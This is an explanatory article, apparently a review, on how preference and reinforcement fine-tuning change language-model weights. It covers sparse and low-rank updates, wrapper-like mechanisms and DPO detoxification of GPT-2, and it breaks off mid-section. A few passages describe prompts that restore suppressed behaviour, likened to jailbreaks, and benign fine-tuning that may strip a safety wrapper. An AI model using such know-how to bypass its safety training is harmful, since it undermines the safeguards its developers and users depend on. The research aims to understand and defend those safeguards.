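# Sparse, low-rank and localized weight changes from preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

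## What fine-tuning changes and how the change is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that multiply its inputs. Developers set these weights in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts them from random starting values until the network predicts a very large collection of text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on much less data, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions or works through mathematics. The weight update, written ΔW for a single matrix, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

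These updates are often small compared with the change in behaviour. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the published weights from before and after that training and counted 86% as unchanged. Across the models it examined, reinforcement learning had altered only about 5% to 30% of the weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured the size of the updates instead of counting the changed weights. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its training, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall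 size, preference training by 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%.

Such figures may support the view that pretraining supplies the abilities and fine-tuning only changes which of them the model uses. That depends a good deal on what "little changed" means and on what the training was doing.

### Training after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Developers collect prompts x with good answers y and minimise

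$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where π_θ is the model with weights θ. Each step raises the probability of the next token of the given answer. This is the same kind of prediction as in pretraining, on more carefully chosen text.

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and learning from human feedback uses such comparisons. In the standard pipeline the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better. A second network, the reward model, learns scores r(x, y) that reproduce these choices, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one answer is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

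$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty on drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

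Researchers estimate the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for each answer and the reference model's. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model gives two possible next words 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

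*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the KL penalty: a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without some restraint the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty stabilizes training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. KL divergence compares only outputs, so the penalty does not directly limit how much the weights change. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes nearly every entry in those weight matrices but leaves the divergence at zero.

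Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that expression for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Write ρ(y) for the log-ratio log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

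$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Training widens the gap between how much likelier the preferred answer has become, relative to the reference, and how much likelier the rejected answer has become. It pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer's likelihood falls further.

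The gap also adds up across the tokens of an answer, so the shift at each token can be modest. With β at 0.1, as in Altaf's DPO runs, σ reaches 90% once the two log-ratios differ by about 22. If both answers are 200 tokens long, changing each token's probability by 5 or 6 percent can produce that difference.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the penalised objective but replaces the learned reward model with a check. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. In its version, an answer earns a fixed reward if a program confirms that it is correct, and nothing otherwise. The training loop samples answers, scores them and raises the probability of the better ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws 16 answers to each question and computes an "advantage" for each. The advantage is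 the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only correctness is rewarded and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update.

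The KL penalty matters more in some training runs than in others. In most of the *Tulu 3* experiments, models that drifted further from their starting point had lower average scores across benchmarks, which is a reason to keep the penalty. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so for most of the training the penalty did not tie the model to its original base.

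SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in where their training answers come from. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) writes both methods in one notation, in which each raises the average of some signal over a set of answers. The answers in SFT come from outside, while in on-policy reinforcement learning the current model produces them, so training mostly reweights text that the model was already fairly likely to write. Measurements of output probabilities are consistent with this. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token distributions before and after RLVR in Qwen2.5-32B, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence, and found almost no difference at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. SFT on the same base model shifted considerably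 more positions.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A layer consists of attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each token, attention computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately.

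The MLP is the part where several of the best-studied changes take place, and its output has a convenient form. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write it, with bias terms omitted, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each i is one neuron. Its key vector k_i determines which residual streams x activate it, and the function f turns the dot product x · k_i into an activation m_i. The neuron then adds its value vector v_i, scaled by m_i, to the stream. GPT-2 medium, the model in the study, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, and its residual stream has 1,024 numbers. Value vectors do not depend on the input, so researchers can take the dot product of v_i with each word's embedding (the vector that represents the word) to see which words the neuron makes more likely. The activation does depend on the input,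 so fine-tuning can switch a neuron off without changing either of its vectors if changes in earlier layers move x so that x · k_i falls.

Two tools help researchers find out what these vectors do. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find a direction that separates, say, toxic from harmless text. The probe that Lee and colleagues trained on GPT-2's last residual stream classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Such accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

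Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its output. A researcher records activations from one run, inserts some of them into another run, and checks whether the output changes. The two runs can use the same model on different prompts, or different models on the same prompt. If inserting activations from one layer of a fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the new behaviour, those activations are enough to cause it in that setting.

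### Four properties of an update

An update is *small* if its norm is small relative to the norm of the original weights. The norm is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The OLMo 2 percentages are ratios of this kind.

An update is *sparse* if most of its entries are zero. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

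where the numerator counts the weights that differ between the two models and n is the number of weights. The weights that did change form the subnetwork. The count depends on a decision about what "differ" means: they treat two weights as equal if the gap is at most 0.00001, in models stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

An update is *low-rank* if it uses few independent directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this precise by splitting any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by strength:

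$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 z_1^\top + s_2 u_2 z_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction z_i, multiplies it by the singular value s_i, and outputs the result along the direction u_i. The z directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the rank-1 component is the first piece.

An update is *localized* if it falls within particular layers, neurons or modules. This is a property of the update across the whole model, so examining a single matrix gives little information about it.

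Two updates to a 4×4 matrix show how far sparsity and rank can come apart:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02&0&0&0\\0&0.02&0&0\\0&0&0.02&0\\0&0&0&0.02\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The updates D and E are equally large, each with a Frobenius norm of 0.04. D changes only 4 of its 16 entries, a sparsity of 75%, but it has rank 4 because it acts on each of the four input coordinates independently. Its four singular values are all 0.02. E changes every entry but has rank 1, because for any given input it adds the same number to all four outputs. Its only nonzero singular value is 0.04. An update can also be both sparse and rank 1, if it fills a single row, or both dense and rank 4, as a matrix of sixteen random numbers almost always is. A sparse change can be spread across the entire network,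 as it would be if D were applied to every matrix of a large model. Applying E to just one matrix would make a localized change that is dense within that matrix.

Developers can also impose a low rank from the start. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and trains only a product AB that is added to it, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the update cannot exceed rank r. With r = 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 65,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers in the whole of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The 76% starting figure is uncertain, because the paper's results for harder mathematics list the same untrained model at 88.2%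 on GSM8K. In those results, training 13 numbers still raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion weights.

When training can change every weight, the rank of the update is harder to state because almost none of its singular values are exactly zero. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that 97% of the update's singular values exceeded one hundredth of the largest. The share for pure noise was 99.6%, so the update looks almost random by this measure. But the update's strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so it can be called high-rank or concentrated depending on the measure.

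### From "little changed" to "still there"

Researchers often use such measurements to draw conclusions about a model's abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve pretrained abilities better than SFT because it updates far fewer weights. Lee and colleagues concluded that after DPO the capabilities GPT-2 had learned in pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed". The argument is that if the weights that implemented an ability have barely changed, the ability is still in the model and might be recoverable.

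Measuring how many weights changed, and by how much, does not show whether a model kept its old abilities, though it plausibly did. An untouched neuron computes something different when its input changes, and many slight changes can add up from layer to layer. The direction of an update also matters, so its norm alone does not show whether it preserves an ability or destroys it. Altaf replaced the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, whose norm is 12.7% of that of the weights, with random updates of the same size. The base model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the model with the real update scored 64.5% in its own chat format. Better evidence comes from trying to recover the old behaviour, for instance by reactivating the neurons that used to produce it, or by checking whether a little retraining restores it faster than a model without the ability could learn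 it.

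## Small transformers that kept their old abilities after fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tried to recover old behaviour from fine-tuned transformers. Most of their models were simple enough that they knew what each could do before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability. More often it adds a wrapper, a small learned transformation on top of the ability, which makes the ability seem lost when it is still in the model.

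### What it means to have an ability

Jain and colleagues split every input x into a part that identifies the task, such as "count the letter a", and a part x_d that holds the data, such as a string of letters. Let f_C(x_d) be the correct answer for task C. A model M has the ability if, for every input in the task's domain, there is a layer l at which

$$\text{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d),$$

where Read_l is a linear map from that layer's activations to an answer. The restriction to a domain is there because no ability covers every input: an 8-bit adder can add, though it fails on larger numbers.

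This definition is generous, because a model can meet it without ever showing the ability. For example, a tuned model whose third layer still computes the number of a's counts as able to count them, even if it doesn't use the result.

Fine-tuning can reuse an ability by applying a further function g, called a wrapper, to its result, which gives g(f_C(x_d)). If some g makes this correct on every input of the new task, the old ability is strongly relevant to that task. If it is correct only on the examples in the tuning data, the ability is weakly relevant. For example, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same mood, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant because it works on most reviews but fails on one that calls the film "definitely not bad". Jain and colleagues could often trace the wrapper to particular neurons or layers in the second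 half of the model.

### Counting letters with a shortcut

One of the two methods used to build the models was Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows exactly which algorithm the model runs. The compiled model that counts the a's in a string has three blocks, each with a single attention head and a small MLP.

The other models were trained on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a string by repeatedly replacing symbols with other symbols, choosing at random among the available rules. Each model was a six-block transformer with about 3 million weights that learned to answer questions about 250-letter strings, such as how many a's there are in the last 40 positions. These models learned their algorithm in training instead of having someone write it for them, which makes them more like ordinary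 language models.

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's. In some or all of the tuning strings, they fixed the difference between the two counts at a constant q. If q is 3, a tuning string with 7 a's has 10 b's, and a model that already counts a's can get the right answer by adding 3. On a new string with 7 a's and 4 b's, this shortcut gives 10 instead of 4.

The tuned models failed in this way. After training only on strings with the fixed difference, at a learning rate of 0.01, the compiled model counted b's correctly in 98.3% of test strings with the difference but only 0.2% of those without it.

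The grammar models' results depended heavily on pretraining, in which Jain and colleagues varied how often the questions asked about each letter. When 99.9% of the questions concerned a, the model could barely count b's before fine-tuning (27.1% correct). When half concerned a and 30% concerned b, it was already 99.9% correct on b, and they treat this existing ability as strongly relevant. The table gives accuracies after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, with q = 1. The last two columns are for test strings without the fixed difference.

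| Pretraining questions about a | Tuning strings with the fixed difference | Counting b, difference present | Counting b, difference absent | Counting a, difference absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | none | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 99.7% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| 99.9% | all | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 50% | none | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 50% | all | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

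A model that could already count b's mostly did not use the shortcut as long as a fifth of the tuning strings contradicted it. When none did, nothing in the tuning data favored the correct method over the shortcut, and even this model's accuracy on ordinary strings fell from 99.9% to 19.6%.

### Recovering the old count

The models in the top half of the table could count a's almost perfectly before fine-tuning, but they seem to have lost that ability. Jain and colleagues looked for that ability in several ways.

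They began with pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on the old task. This product estimates how much deleting the weight would help the model count a's. They then deleted the highest-scoring weights in one step. In grammar models with a weakly relevant ability and a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points, but only after tuning on strings with the fixed difference.

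Since they chose the neurons for their effect on the old task, the deletions might have made the model better at counting a's without uncovering an ability it already had. This is plausible because Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, matched full fine-tuning of large models by zeroing fewer than 0.05% of their weights. The fifteen neurons deleted here, with 192 weights each, make up about 0.1% of a 3-million-weight model. But Lu and colleagues used training to find which weights to delete, whereas a single round of scoring gives far less opportunity to build a counting algorithm from nothing.

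Linear probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained one on the output of each block and could usually read off the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model. The probes did clearly worse when the old ability was only weakly relevant and the model was fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates compared.

In another experiment, changing the prompt brought back the old behaviour without further changes to the weights. In pretraining, each counting question began with one of three tokens. One was a general token used for every letter, and the other two were used only for the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's in questions that began with the general token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when the question began with that token, but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common in pretraining.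 Jain and colleagues compare this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do.

The study's best-known test is reverse fine-tuning, which trains the tuned model on the old task again and measures how soon the ability returns. The baseline was a model pretrained to count b's and then taught to count a's. It needed about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Tuned models with a strongly relevant ability recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps, even at a low learning rate, while those with a weakly relevant ability took about 3,000 steps.

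The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not very large, and it occurs in the case the wrapper account was mainly designed for. The baseline was demanding, since a model that counts one letter already has much of what it needs to count another. Still, the slower recovery suggests that some of the old computation had changed. Deliberate attempts to remove the ability were no more effective. When Jain and colleagues trained models to answer questions about the letter a with the number of b's, reverse fine-tuning restored the right answers about as quickly as before.

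### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights, trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions that list features such as a twist or a bad ending. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists by leaving out all stories with twists and, in some cases, adding the instruction "twist" to stories that had none. The control was a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. They then trained all the models on stories with twists and counted the twists in their output with a GPT-3.5 classifier that was 92% accurate.

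Leaving out the twist stories did not suppress the behaviour well, and the models still wrote twists in 44% or 69% of stories, depending on the learning rate. The models trained with the misleading instruction are more informative because they started reverse fine-tuning at 12%, the same level as the control. After 30 steps they had reached 44% and 56% at the two learning rates, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps they were at 81% and 69%, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%.

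Almost every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/16, so the samples were probably small and the gap at 30 steps could easily be chance. The loss curves are stronger evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models predicted stories with twists better than the control ever did. Probes also classified the stories nearly as well after fine-tuning as before, and better than probes on the control.

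### When fine-tuning altered the ability

The claim that fine-tuning "rarely" alters abilities depends a lot on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning with learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. Such low rates are common, but they make large changes less likely.

Attention maps show how strongly the compiled counter draws on each letter, and they changed with the learning rate. The original model attended only to a's. Jain and colleagues tuned it to count b's on strings without the fixed difference between the numbers of a's and b's. At a learning rate of 0.001, it still attended to a's and hardly learned the new task, with 27.2% correct. At 0.01, it attended to both letters and reached 98.8%, and a little reverse fine-tuning at a very low rate restored its ability to count a's. At 0.1,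 it counted b's perfectly, but gentle reverse fine-tuning no longer restored the count of a's. When all the tuning strings had the fixed difference, the model kept attending to a's even at the high rates, because the shortcut uses the number of a's to find the number of b's.

They also compiled a model that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters, and its last block reads off the one at the required rank. Fine-tuning it to return a different rank should require changing only the last block. This is roughly what happened at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the sorting survived and the model scored 91.1% on the new task. At 0.001, training distorted the sorting and accuracy was only 28.5%. At 0.1, the sorting was also distorted but the model reached 99.3%, so it had presumably replaced its old method with another.

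### Entity tracking in Llama

Unlike the compiled counter, Llama-7B was trained on ordinary text. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied it and three published or newly trained models fine-tuned from it. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and end with an incomplete sentence, "Box F contains the". Guessing among the objects would give 14% accuracy.

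Prakash and colleagues looked for a circuit, meaning a set of components that can produce the behaviour on their own. They patched in activations from a different prompt, one connection at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about the structure of the sentence that mentions the box. The second uses this to detect the object's position, the third passes the position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth retrieves the object at that position. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in each model, with the output of every other attention head fixed at its average.

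| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

The 72 heads recover 88% or 89% of the accuracy of the models trained on arithmetic, while random sets of heads recover almost nothing. These percentages slightly overstate how much of the improvement the old circuit explains, because most of that accuracy was there before the fine-tuning. The original heads alone account for 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original circuit. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

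Prakash and colleagues found which step had improved by transferring activations between models. When they inserted the outputs of Goat-7B's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B on the same prompt, Llama's accuracy rose to Goat's level. The base model could evidently use the tuned model's activations, so fine-tuning had kept the old way of encoding the objects. This is good evidence that an existing mechanism survived and grew stronger. But the change did not hide anything, as the shortcut in the counting models did, and it supports only part of the wrapper account. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied a single task.

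### Tests since 2025

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose tasks that the base model did badly at. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between components mattered and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The circuit's components stayed largely the same, while its connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers.

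This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning only adds something at the end of a computation. It is weaker evidence that the model built a new mechanism, because a slight change in a connection's score can move it into or out of the top 5%. But the layers that Wang and colleagues identified mattered for training. When they gave five of those layers a higher LoRA rank, accuracy on the same arithmetic task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five layers chosen at random.

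*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations in fine-tuned Qwen2 and Llama-3.2-1B changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. The residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so large differences near the output do not show that fine-tuning changed those layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which attaches the tuned model's late layers to the base model's early layers. If the new behaviour appears, the changes in the late layers are enough to produce it, as expected of a late wrapper; otherwise, the late layers need input that only the tuned early layers provide.

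Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of whether knowledge is hidden or erased, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They taught transformers new facts without repeating the old ones. Under some conditions, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned as training on only the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

They explain this with a small model in which each fact i has a key

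$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

All facts share the direction μ, while e_i belongs to one fact. Two keys therefore overlap by about α, and training on new facts shifts the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts stay distinct from one another, but this shared shift makes the new answers score higher than the old ones. The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each state to a fixed size, so a larger shared part makes the part specific to each fact smaller. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs those specific parts, so training reverses the shared shift and many old facts become readable again.

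Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it could already produce. They trained it either on invented people with random employers and cities or on real products whose makers it could not previously name. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases and recovered with further training only when the new facts were about invented people. They then subtracted the rank-1 component of the update from every weight matrix in the transformer blocks. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, including those that further training had not. Subtracting a random rank-1 matrix of the same size did not change recall.

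A removable part of the update was hiding knowledge that was still in the model, as a wrapper would. But this part spanned every block, whereas the wrappers in the counting models occupied only a few neurons. The slow decline remained after the edit, which suggests that fine-tuning also gradually erased some knowledge. In the transformers that Palit and colleagues trained from scratch, higher learning rates deepened the initial collapse, so some of the damage that researchers attribute to them may be reversible.

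### How far the account reaches

The clearest wrappers come from tasks with a single correct answer and a shortcut that the experimenters planted. Open-ended abilities such as writing or giving advice have no simple function f_C to read out, and the TinyStories experiment covers only one feature of very simple stories. The studies of natural models support the broader claim that fine-tuning reuses what the model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also describes post-training as tuning a mechanism from pretraining, and cites work in which SFT and DPO improved a model's use of its context mostly through existing mechanisms. These results do not imply that the change is a small addition near the output.

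Jain and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on a harmless task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning leaves a model's internal refusal signal in place but changes the late computation that acts on it.

Their experiments, like those on entity tracking, arithmetic and new facts, trained models to imitate given text. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may disturb old abilities less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how well reinforcement learning and imitation training preserve pretrained circuits. Preference tuning does not always produce a wrapper in the late layers. In GPT-2, Lee and colleagues traced the effect of DPO to small shifts spread across many layers.

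## How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while its toxic vectors stayed

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO until its output was far less abusive, and then looked for what had changed inside it. The weights that promoted swear words and insults were almost unaltered, but they had become less active because small changes elsewhere in the model had shifted the inputs that reach them. Later papers often cite this as evidence that preference training bypasses an ability without removing it. The experiment supports that claim more firmly for a particular set of neurons than for the general ability to write toxic text.

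### Finding the toxic vectors

The search started from the linear probe on GPT-2's last residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained the probe on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens of each comment. They used 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic and held back a tenth for testing. The probe's 94% accuracy on the test comments would be less impressive if most of them were non-toxic, since a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would then score well too.

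A trained probe and a value vector are both directions in the residual stream, so Lee and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They took the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe, out of the model's 98,304, and called them toxic vectors. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

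Most of the words these vectors promote fit the label "toxic". Vector 770 in layer 19 (counting layers from 0) promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Vector 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and a vector in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". Some of these words also appear in ordinary criticism, so the label is a loose one. A singular value decomposition of the 128 vectors gave one main direction for swearing and insults and others for sexual terms.

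How much a neuron promotes a word depends on its activation as well as its value vector. Leaving aside what later layers do, adding m_i v_i to a residual stream x gives

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i),$$

where e_w is the embedding of the word w. If the activation m_i is positive, the neuron makes words aligned with v_i more likely. If it is negative, the same neuron makes them less likely.

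### Training against toxic continuations

GPT-2 generated both continuations in each preference pair for the DPO training, and no person ranked them. The prompts were sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the preferred continuation, GPT-2 always chose its most likely next token. For the rejected one, it was steered with PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations as it writes so that the text takes on a chosen attribute. Here PPLM used the toxicity probe to make the text toxic.

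This produced 24,576 pairs. Training stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs according to the preprint and about 6,700 according to the published version. With four pairs per batch, that is roughly 1,500 to 1,700 updates.

GPT-2 would have written the preferred continuations anyway, so the training mainly had to make the toxic alternatives less likely. The same probe was used to steer the generation of the toxic texts and to identify the toxic vectors, so it is less surprising that the training affected those vectors than it would be with human preferences. Pairs from another source might have changed the model differently.

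### How much less toxic the model became

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset by cutting 100,000 sentences from the web in half and using the first halves as prompts. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2 on its "challenge" subset, 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. Gehman and colleagues found that many of the prompts that drew toxic text from every model they tried were toxic themselves, while others were innocent openings of common phrases, such as "full of". The scores therefore measure GPT-2's toxicity on a hard test and are a poor guide to how often it is abusive in ordinary use.

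Perspective API, an automated service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Two other measures checked for damage to the model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of real text, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The F1 score measures how many tokens the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones.

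| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Vector 770 of layer 19 subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Main direction of the 128 vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

DPO cut the toxicity score by more than half. Given the prompt "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word, while the tuned one wrote "cow, this is a great book!" Perplexity rose by only about 8%. But the training prompts and the perplexity test both came from Wikitext-2, so the test could miss damage to how the model handles other kinds of text.

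The middle rows of the table come from a test of the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream at each generation step, choosing the multiple so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's. Subtracting a single value vector was enough to lower toxicity by a third, which shows that its direction affects the output. But the neuron may not have been causing the toxicity, because the subtraction removes the direction from the stream whichever neurons put it there.

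The toxicity scores also depend on Perspective, a tool with known problems. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on human text but only 80% on text from GPT-2. They treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real collection of text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing each new version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of them toxic.

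The gap between 0.453 and 0.208 is probably too large for these problems to explain, as long as the same version of Perspective API scored both models, but comparing the numbers with another paper's is risky. The scores can't be rechecked after December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists as the service's last day. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) also found a drop using a different classifier, Detoxify. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, they trained GPT-2 medium on the same kind of pairs, and its toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.210.

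### An offset in the residual stream

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2's weights before and after DPO and found that training had not weakened the toxic vectors. All of the model's parameters, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original values.

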